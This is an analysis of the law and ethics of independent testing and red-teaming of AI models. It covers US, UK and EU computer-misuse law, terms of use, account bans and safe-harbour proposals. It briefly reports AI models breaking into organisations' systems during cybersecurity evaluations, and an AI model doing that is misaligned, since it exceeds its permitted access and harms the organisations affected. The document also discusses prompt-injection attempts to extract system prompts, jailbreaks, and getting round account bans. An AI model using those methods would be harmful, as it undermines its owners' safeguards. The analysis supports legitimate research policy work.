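In 2020 the federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four that held a user could commit the offence by breaking a policy or terms of service, and three that required the user to get past a technical barrier. A query that broke the terms of service but got past no technical barrier might therefore have been criminal in Massachusetts and lawful in California.

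*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the case closest to an AI audit. Researchers wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that punishing them would violate their freedom of speech. The court instead held that breaking the terms would not in itself be a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case as moot. The decision came from a trial court, so it did not bind other courts.

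The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held that users exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren had not done so, because he had access to the database, whatever his reasons for searching it. The court compared these limits to gates that are either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier can lower a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

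In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, considered web pages that can be read without a password. hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles with automated software, and LinkedIn had sent a letter telling it to stop. The court found that collecting the profiles was probably not access without authorisation, because they were open to anyone and LinkedIn therefore had no permission to withdraw.

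A month later, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, which it defined much as the section 1201 exemption does. The department also said it would not charge people merely for breaking terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring sites. It has apparently not issued separate guidance on testing AI models. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop an owner from suing.

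### The fears of 2020 compared with the law now

Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed a hosted image classifier, a tester with a legitimate account, and terms of use modelled on Google's. For each kind of attack, they asked whether it would be an offence:

| What the tester does | Access, broad view | Access, narrow view | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
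| Infers training data, or copies the model, from its answers | Possible | No | No |
| Makes the model do a task its owner did not intend | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrupts the data the model learns from | Possible | No | Yes |
| Tampers with a model while others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploits a bug in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow view, as it largely did in *Van Buren*, so the "broad view" column mostly no longer applies. The ruling probably helped chatbot testers more than the table suggests. The table lists "no" for altered inputs under the broad view only because the assumed terms did not prohibit them. Longpre and colleagues later found that leading chatbot companies' terms prohibited much safety research. Under terms like those, the answer could have been "yes" in four regions of the country.

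The damage column still applies, but its entry for unintended tasks looks doubtful. In the example, researchers got an image classifier to count squares. The classifier computed its labels as usual, and nothing in it changed. If a wrong label does not impair the system, it is hard to see why a correct label put to an unexpected use would. *Van Buren* also supports a narrower reading of damage, since the Supreme Court described damage and loss in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives an answer its owner has forbidden has not been damaged.

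### AI agents that act for a user

The most important new ruling is in a lawsuit that Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can buy things for its user. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued after telling Perplexity that it did not have Amazon's permission to do this.

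Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how Amazon first won an order against Perplexity. The trial judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through members' accounts after Facebook told it by letter to stop.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) wrote for the court that access means entering a computer system and that the CFAA punishes a person who does so. The court reasoned that the customer entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the customer's computer. Smith added that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading might have made ordinary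 shoppers criminals. Yona reports that Amazon asked the court on 18 August to rehear the case with more judges. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, and the ruling stood.

Testers who have an AI agent send their queries are therefore probably the ones accessing the model, and need authorisation just as if they had typed the queries themselves. A company that only supplies testing software is less likely to count as accessing the model. A testing service that queries the model from its own servers can't rely on the ruling, because its computers communicate with the owner's.

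*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomed the decision but stressed that it was narrow. *Power Ventures* is still law, and the court did not decide whether the access was authorised. In comments published with the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where this left Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now sue instead.

### Asking a chatbot for its system prompt

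Lawsuits between medical AI companies involved conduct closer to ordinary chatbot testing. OpenEvidence (2025) alleged in its complaint that a competitor, Pathway Medical, carried out dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, meaning queries worded to get round a chatbot's restrictions and make it reveal confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported that Pathway had also allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Florida to gain access.

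Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gave a much milder account. According to Pathway, its chief medical officer, a Canadian doctor, had held one 15-minute chat under his real name. He had entered an invalid US provider number because Canadian doctors don't have valid ones, and the chatbot had answered that his questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that the CFAA did not apply to a public website, that it had obtained nothing protected, and that the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts was not a loss under the Act.

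The first argument is strong if the same chat was possible without logging in, as Pathway maintained. The second is weaker in a criminal case, because the CFAA also punishes attempts. The third is unsettled, because the Ninth Circuit did not say whether the trial judge in the Amazon case was right to count the hours that staff spent on tools to detect and block Perplexity's assistant. If such hours count, an owner could reach $5,000 just by investigating a tester.

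No court seems to have ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, but the two companies settled in October 2026, according to *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026).

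An owner who brought a similar case after *Van Buren* would have to show that the system prompt was behind a closed gate. Telling the chatbot to keep the prompt secret seems a poor gate, since the chatbot processes the prompt with every query and might repeat it to anyone who asks in the right words. A tester who logged in with someone else's credentials would have a separate legal problem, even if the questions were harmless.

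### Four hard cases

A tester who uses an ordinary account to upload an adversarially altered photograph to a hosted classifier is very unlikely to commit an offence, because the tester is allowed to upload photographs and see labels, and a wrong label does not change the classifier. This could change if the classifier learns from what users upload, because the altered photographs might then corrupt it. The number of queries also matters. The Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, which might slow down a small company's server. The damage offence requires intent, which is harder to deny if the tester carries on after the company complains. The dishonest clinic from the earlier example would be committing fraud whether or not it had broken the CFAA.

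**Querying after a ban.** *Power Ventures* is the main danger here. The Justice Department's policy also treats permission as withdrawn once someone has received and understood a clear written order to stop. A ban may be less clear than such an order, since an automatic system may have closed the account over a suspicious payment. But a researcher who is told that their testing is unwelcome, and then logs in again another way, is taking a serious risk. If the chatbot is open to people without an account, *hiQ* favors the researcher, because LinkedIn's letter made no difference to pages that anyone could read.

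**A second account.** If the owner hasn't banned the tester, opening a second account usually breaks only the terms of service, which is a contract matter. *Sandvig* and the Justice Department's policy both favour the tester, even if the account uses an invented name. After a ban, a new account looks like a way round the owner's refusal. Borrowing a colleague's account may be no better. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had lost access to his former employer's database and got in through a current employee's password. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and conceded that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability for the use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The settlement doesn't bind anyone else, but it shows that the protection for public pages doesn't extend to pages behind a login. The author who finished his project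 with two new accounts after Midjourney banned him therefore faced more risk under the CFAA than under section 1201.

Whether obtaining other people's data from a model is an offence depends largely on where the data came from. A language model may repeat a telephone number that it memorised in training. It computes that answer from the same weights that serve every user, so it is hard to identify a gate that the tester went through. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly saw no offence on the narrow view in using a model's answers to infer its training data. A chatbot connected to a database might instead return another customer's stored conversation. That conversation was in a part of the system closed to the tester, so obtaining it is much closer to the conduct that *Van Buren* describes.

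The offence requires intentional access, so a tester who comes across one such conversation by accident has a good defence, but that defence does not cover repeating the query to collect a hundred more. The Justice Department's policy might protect a tester who retrieves only enough to confirm the flaw and reports it. Privacy law applies separately, and in the EU and UK anyone who stores the data may have duties to the people it describes.

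### The United Kingdom

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act (1990) is broader than the American access offence. It covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function in order to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The Act does not require a technical barrier, and a good motive is no defence. Sending a query makes a computer perform a function, so a tester's liability depends almost entirely on whether the access is unauthorised and whether the tester knows it.

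In 1997, the English High Court decided *DPP v. Bignell*, a case much like *Van Buren*. Two police officers had obtained records from the police computer for private reasons, and the court held that they had not committed the offence. Two years later, in *Allison*, the House of Lords criticised some of the reasoning and held that permission to view some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The employee in that case could open the customer accounts assigned to her but had no authority to open the rest.

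A tester who uploads an adversarial photograph to a public service uses the kind of access that the owner offers everyone, so the risk is probably low, though it is higher if the tester has read terms that expressly forbid the test. After a ban, the tester knows that the owner has refused consent, and opening a second account does not change that. *Allison* would count against someone who retrieved another customer's conversation. Recklessness is enough for the separate offence of unauthorised acts that impair a computer, so sending a very large number of queries may be riskier than in the US.

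Campaigners have long wanted a legal defence for researchers, and two attempts to create one were under way in 2026. The June issue of *Policy Pulse* describes a draft defence in the National Security Bill. It would protect only UK nationals with chartered status from the UK Cyber Security Council, and only when they scan systems. About 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals would qualify. A robustness test goes beyond scanning, so the defence might not cover it even for those 300.

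The other attempt was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would only have required the government to report within 12 months on whether a defence was needed. According to the September issue of *Policy Pulse*, a House of Lords committee had held two sittings that month without reaching the amendment and had one sitting left. Neither attempt had given researchers a defence by the time of that issue, though the amendment's sponsors could still raise it at a later stage.

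### Germany and Latvia

Unlike British law, section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes access to data not meant for the person only if the data is specially protected and the person gets past that protection. An ordinary query to a public classifier does not get past any protection. But even very weak protection can count. In 2024 a court fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password that was readable in the company's own software.

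In November 2024 Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft reform. It would have made access lawful if the person intended to find a security gap and report it to the system's operator, its manufacturer or the national cybersecurity agency (BSI), and the access was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed that month and parliament never passed the draft. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. *Policy Pulse* describes a separate German draft from July 2026 that would require the BSI to pass unpatched flaws to the foreign intelligence service, which might make researchers less willing to report to the agency.

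In July 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence proposed explicitly allowing researchers to examine the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure, but only as far as necessary to find, verify and report a vulnerability. Researchers could not overburden the system or endanger its security, data or operation. Organisations could not use their own terms to narrow these rights. The August issue of *Policy Pulse* analyses the proposed text.

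*Policy Pulse* mainly criticises the proposal for basing protection on what happens to the system rather than on the researcher's intent. A careful tester could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. The proposal also leaves the criminal code unchanged. It relies on a statement in an explanatory note that such access would not be an offence, which doesn't bind prosecutors or courts. Researchers would also be forbidden to use a vulnerability to confirm its impact, which would seriously hinder robustness testing because finding an adversarial example means making the model fail.

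### Security holes and bad behaviour

All these protections concern security, so they have the same gap as the section 1201 exemption. EU cybersecurity law, for example, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which leaves out flaws that harm patients without any attack.

| Protection | Adversarial images | More mistakes on dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Probably covered | Probably not |
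| UK draft defence | Covered only if the test counts as scanning | No |
| German draft of 2024 | Probably covered | Probably not |
| Latvian proposal | Perhaps, but using the flaw to confirm its impact is forbidden | Probably not |

The gap in protection between security research and bias research matters least in the US, where someone who compares error rates through an open account probably has authorised access already and so needs no special protection from the CFAA. It becomes important if the owner bans the researcher. A security researcher could then at least ask federal prosecutors to apply the 2022 policy, but a bias researcher who had done the same thing might have only the policy's assurance about terms of service, which does not cover access that the owner has expressly withdrawn.

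## Terms of use, account bans and safe harbours

A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms of use is unlikely to face criminal charges for that alone, but the owner can sue for breach of contract or, far more easily, close the account. If the account belongs to a university laboratory, everyone there may lose access.

Contract law mainly compensates the owner for losses, and a researcher who has paid for a few thousand queries has rarely caused any that the owner could prove. A competitor can cause much larger losses, as the damages against World Programming show. Some owners also try to claim for bad publicity. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the site. X said the group had breached the site's terms in the way it collected posts, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost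 advertising. A federal trial court dismissed the case in 2024. It found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and that the losses came from the reports, not from how the group had collected the posts.

Suspension is the more likely penalty because the owner can impose it without going to court. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received about 52,000 appeals and granted about 1,700 of them, or 3%. Most of the banned users were probably not researchers, but the figures give little reason to think that an appeal is a reliable remedy.

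By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Longpre's team kept most details private to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how many cases there were or what the researchers had done. Midjourney suspended accounts most often. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses and gave no refunds, so repeated bans could cost a user hundreds of dollars.

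A ban can also affect people who had nothing to do with the test. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. The group lost the official tools it used for other projects, and more than two dozen outside researchers and journalists who relied on the group lost their data. An AI laboratory runs a similar risk if all its projects share one account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to give access to a "person or entity" that it has banned, so a colleague who lends the laboratory another account puts that account at risk.

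Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers, afraid of losing access, choose less sensitive topics or share their findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also described researchers' worries about future jobs at AI companies. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the idea.

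### Clauses in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals who use ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to individuals who use Claude. Anthropic's usage policy also covers developers and businesses. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The table compares these terms with Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025), an open-weight language model.

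| Subject | ChatGPT | Claude | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, unless the law overrides the ban | The same | The licence allows copying and modification |
| Automated querying | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Only with an API key or explicit permission | No limit, since users run the model themselves |
| Safety testing | Users may not bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic" | Users may not remove or circumvent safety measures |
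| Training on the model's answers | Not to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Not for any AI model without permission | Allowed, but the name of a released model must begin with "Llama" |
| Publishing test results | No specific ban | No specific ban, but a general one on harming Anthropic's reputation | No specific ban |

Ordinary robustness tests mostly stay within these rules. A researcher who asks the same harmless question in five ways and compares the answers isn't bypassing anything. Tests of refusals are the main problem, because a successful one gets past a safety measure.

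The rules on automation give testers a reason to use the API. A script that put the same question to ChatGPT's website 900 times would be extracting output automatically. OpenAI's separate agreement for API customers forbids only extraction that the service itself doesn't permit. But ChatGPT and the API may have different filters and hidden instructions, so a test through the API doesn't show exactly what ChatGPT's users would see.

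Some of the methods described earlier need permission under Anthropic's rule on training. Training a substitute model or a lie detector on Claude's answers, for example, counts as using outputs to train an AI model. OpenAI's narrower rule probably allows both, since a substitute built for a single audit hardly competes with ChatGPT.

A tester who downloads a model has no account to lose, but the licence may still restrict the test. Fine-tuning Llama 4 to see which abilities its safety training suppresses would probably break Meta's policy. Meta's licence also gives no rights to individuals who live in the EU or companies based there. Other owners set very few conditions. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model if copies keep the licence notice.

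OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) bar customers from modifying or passing on OpenAI software that they install on their own computers, and allow them to use it only with OpenAI's services. The hospital's auditor should check the hospital's licence for similar terms, because even running the program in isolation to test it might breach them.

### Bans on publishing benchmarks

Since the 1980s, some software companies' licence terms have forbidden customers to publish benchmark results. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests had made Oracle's database look slow.

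The best-known court case about terms that forbid publishing test results is *People v. Network Associates* (2003). Network Associates made security software, and it told customers on its disks and download page not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In 1999, the magazine *Network World* published a comparison of firewalls in which the company's product did badly. The company cited the ban and demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general sued, and a state trial court ordered the company to stop using the wording.

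The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests, because the court didn't decide whether a clearly worded ban inside a licence would be valid. It found the wording deceptive because listing the ban among "rules and regulations" might make customers think the law required it. The ban was also missing from the licence agreement, which stated that it was the complete contract.

Individual researchers now have better protection under the federal Consumer Review Fairness Act (2016), which voids terms in standard contracts that stop an individual customer from publishing a review or "performance assessment". A researcher with a personal ChatGPT account could probably rely on it, but a company with API access could not. The Act protects only publication, so a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot may be free to publish the results but still have broken the contract by getting them.

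Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". The Act would probably stop Anthropic from enforcing this rule against an individual's honest test report. But the same terms let Anthropic suspend a user's access at any time without notice, and it would be hard to prove that a critical report was the reason.

### Which terms bind a tester

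A contract binds only someone who has accepted it. In the US, clicking "I agree" when opening an account is normally enough, but it is harder to show that a visitor who never logged in accepted anything. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial court found that Meta's terms didn't cover public pages that a company collected while logged out. A tester who uses a chatbot without an account could make a similar argument, although its strength would depend on how the terms are worded and how prominently the site displays them.

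Federal copyright law can also override a contract. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act blocks state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and contracts fall under state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that contract rights are generally not equivalent, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. Another appeals court upheld a licence's ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), even though copyright law might have allowed the reverse engineering. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court covering New York rejected a lyrics website's contract claim because the claim was essentially about copying.

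This disagreement probably helps testers only with bans on collecting outputs, which resemble bans on copying. The testers' argument is stronger because OpenAI and Anthropic assign users whatever rights the companies have in outputs. A ban on jailbreaking would probably survive in any of these courts, because it restricts what users do to the service, and copyright includes no right to control that.

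EU law gives more protection to someone with a copy of a program than to someone who queries a hosted model. Under the Software Directive, a contract can't ban observing and testing a program, but this protects only people with a right to use a copy, such as the hospital, and not chatbot users. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) frees consumers from seriously one-sided standard terms, but a researcher who tests a chatbot for work isn't normally a consumer.

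Weak copyright protection can leave EU testers worse off. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a website that had collected flight data from Ryanair's site. EU law gives users of protected databases some rights that a contract cannot remove. The court held that these rights don't apply to unprotected databases, so their owners can restrict users by contract. If chatbot outputs have no copyright, an owner could use the same reasoning to defend a ban on collecting them.

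### Two kinds of safe harbour

Since the law leaves most of these terms in place, Longpre and colleagues asked the companies to make voluntary promises. They first compared the policies of seven developers:

| What the company offered in March 2024 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Full legal protection for safety research | None |
| A limited promise or exemption | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere |
| Significant detail about how it enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic |
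| Some explanation when it blocks a query | Google, Inflection |
| A way to appeal | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

The survey covers written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Some entries are also out of date, since Anthropic now accepts appeals.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments for AI companies. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their access as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201 of the DMCA, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. The promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution, because that decision belongs to the government.

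A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even when the results go against its interests. It also lets researchers appeal suspensions and restores accounts that it suspended by mistake. Without a technical safe harbour, a researcher who is protected from lawsuits could still lose access in the middle of a project.

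In return, researchers may test only the systems the policy covers and must not disrupt the service or harm its users. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

Companies could decide who qualifies either before or after a problem arises. In the first case, a university or non-profit approves researchers, gives them access through its own API keys, and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. In the second case, researchers register their plans in advance, and the company checks the registration if it flags an account. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who answers within about 30 days.

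### Objections

The most obvious objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so someone who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud would have no protection. They also point out that the current rules discourage honest testers more than criminals, who look for the same flaws and don't care about the terms.

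This reply works better for the legal safe harbour than for the technical one. The company can still sue an impostor once it learns the truth. But if it leaves an account open while someone collects dangerous information, it can't take that information back after a later review. Registration reduces this risk by letting the company check who the researchers are. It also favours people at well-known institutions, because one suggested criterion is membership of a recognised research organisation. Reid Southen, a co-author of the proposal and the artist whose accounts Midjourney suspended, might not have qualified.

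Companies may also object to the cost of reviewing thousands of applications and appeals. They can delegate some of this work to universities and non-profits, which would gain access for their own researchers. This seems practical for large universities, but an institution that is responsible for all misuse of its keys may become as cautious as the company.

Companies and researchers also disagree about who should judge good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company could withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company doesn't decide alone. They would leave disputes to a court or an independent reviewer. A court may take years, so the independent reviewer matters more for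 a suspended account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs more work on counterarguments and more evidence about its effects.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of the proposal. But almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the proposal's authors, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

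OpenAI made the clearest change by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. Anthropic now adjusts safeguards for users in cybersecurity and the life sciences who are approved through its verification programmes. These programmes mainly help people who use Claude for sensitive work, and a researcher who wants to jailbreak Claude still needs prior authorisation. Both companies choose outside testers themselves. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

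The framework in that article is the closest thing to a shared standard. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, and it published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* in January 2026. A company that adopts the statement agrees not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections, and waives conflicting terms "on a limited basis". The statement defines good-faith research to include tests for any "unintended outcome", so it covers testing whether a classifier makes more mistakes on dark skin, which most of the security protections leave out.

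The statement is mainly a legal safe harbour. A company that has waived a term shouldn't suspend someone for breaking it, but the statement includes no appeal and no promise to restore accounts. It covers only research that the tester reports to the company while the programme is active. It doesn't bind third parties, so if the hospital adopted it, the software company could still sue the auditor. HackerOne says in its guidance, but not in the statement itself, that companies shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

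It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the AI statement. The launch announcement by HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and Uber as customers, but not as adopters of the statement. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that opt in get a badge on their programme page, which testers can check before starting.

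No US statute appears to provide a safe harbour for outside testers of AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. In June 2025, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended a safe harbour for outside AI evaluators, modelled on the protection for security researchers. California's frontier AI law, passed three months later, protects certain employees who report serious dangers but contains no safe harbour for outside testers.

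### The EU Code of Practice

The strongest promise against retaliation is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Before releasing a model, signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and must give them adequate access, information and time. A signatory may skip outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

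Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions on the market, its written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide access through an API, at their offices, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and need an evaluator's permission to train models on the test queries or answers.

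Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. This covers both lawsuits and account bans, so it combines the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
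- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

The main weakness is that the company chooses who receives this protection. The code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and the promise not to retaliate covers only those with access under the measure. An independent researcher who tests Claude through an ordinary account is still subject to Anthropic's usual terms. The code doesn't help the hospital's auditor either, because a program that only sorts photographs of skin marks isn't a general-purpose model.

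## Ethical limits on testing without permission

Staying within the law and the terms of use doesn't settle whether a test is right. After *Sandvig v. Barr*, testing a hiring website's algorithm with fictitious employers is probably not a crime in the US, even if the site's terms forbid it. But if a careless team posts 50 invented jobs there, and each attracts 40 applicants who spend half an hour applying, the test takes 1,000 hours from job seekers who never agreed to help.

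The hospital's auditor could have the opposite problem. Suppose the auditor decrypts the classifier to find out why it makes more mistakes on dark skin. This is arguably illegal, because the US exemption for security research probably doesn't cover that purpose. But the auditor also finds an instruction in the program to return "harmless" whenever the classifier takes too long to answer. Tests on a computer with little else running would have missed this instruction, which could lead the hospital to send a patient with skin cancer home on a busy day.

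### The case for testing without consent

Patients bear most of the risk from the classifier's mistakes, though they didn't choose the classifier and usually don't know it exists. The software company would lose money if the classifier failed, but a patient could lose far more. If consent matters because people should decide which risks they take, it is odd to ask only the company for permission to test it.

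The company also has a reason to keep flaws quiet, since publishing one costs it sales at once and the flaw might otherwise never cost it anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Companies do sometimes disclose problems, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed, so it might have been able to keep the break-ins secret.

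A tester also has to show that no less intrusive test would answer the question, and many plans probably fail this requirement. The hospital's auditor can compare error rates on light and dark skin using labels alone, so measuring the gap doesn't justify decrypting the program. Decryption might be justified to find the cause of the gap, if the auditor has asked the company and received no answer.

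Together, these points are a good argument against giving the owner a veto, but they don't entitle the tester to burden anyone else. The job seekers in the first example are part of the public the test was supposed to protect. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the test itself puts little risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

### The owner's objections

An owner with nothing to hide can still object to a test. A company may have spent millions on its weights, and an auditor who extracts them creates another copy that a thief could steal, perhaps from a less secure computer. Publishing only error rates reveals few trade secrets, but the extra copy is a risk until the auditor deletes it.

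Testing can also cost the owner money, because a label-only attack can take millions of queries and the owner of a free hosted service pays for the computing. Somebody then has to check the findings. *Policy Pulse* reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed five flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified and found only one valid. The sample is tiny, but the maintainer had to investigate all five.

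Another objection is that attackers may exploit a published weakness faster than others can fix it, as *The Menlo Report*, an ethical framework for computer-security research, points out (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012). The owner then has to rush out a repair while its customers are at risk.

Partial access can also lead to false alarms. An outsider who tests the wrong version of a model, or the right version without its usual filters, may report a danger that customers don't face. Apple made this complaint about the NeuralHash collisions.

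These are good reasons to restrict how a tester works, but not to let the owner forbid the test. A tester can limit the number of queries, protect and then delete the weights, and withhold details that would help an attacker. False alarms are harder to avoid, because often only the owner knows what the tester got wrong. The tester can send the owner a draft, ask for corrections by a fixed date, and publish after that date even if the owner doesn't reply. An owner who ignores the draft has little basis for complaining about errors it could have corrected.

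### Four principles

*The Menlo Report* takes three principles from the Belmont Report (1979), a guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth about law. US rules on human subjects mainly protect people whom researchers interact with or hold private information about, and a study of a classifier may involve no such people. The Menlo working group instead considered whether research could harm people at all, including through devices such as medical implants.

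| Principle | What it requires | Working limit for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | People take part voluntarily, knowing the risks. Researchers also respect people whom the work affects without studying them. | Get consent from anyone the test deliberately involves, or have a review board waive it |
| Beneficence (balancing benefit and harm) | Researchers weigh probable harm against the benefit to society | Use no more queries or personal data than the question needs |
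| Justice (fairness) | Researchers don't pick people for convenience or load the burdens on one group | Don't test on one clinic's patients because they are easy to reach |
| Respect for law and public interest | Researchers check the law, explain their methods and answer for their actions | Write down the purpose and the legal risks before starting |

Under US rules, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and researchers tell people afterwards where appropriate. The careless hiring test would probably fail the welfare condition. The team might have avoided most of the harm by stating in each advertisement that the job was fictitious, provided this didn't affect the algorithm.

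Many independent testers have no review board, and the Menlo working group acknowledged that boards often lack technical expertise. But testers are not neutral judges of their own plans. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013) describes the pressure on researchers to publish, get tenure and deliver on grants. When a researcher weighs the risks of a test against its benefits, only benefits to society count, not these career gains. A tester without a board could at least ask someone outside the project to argue against the test before it begins.

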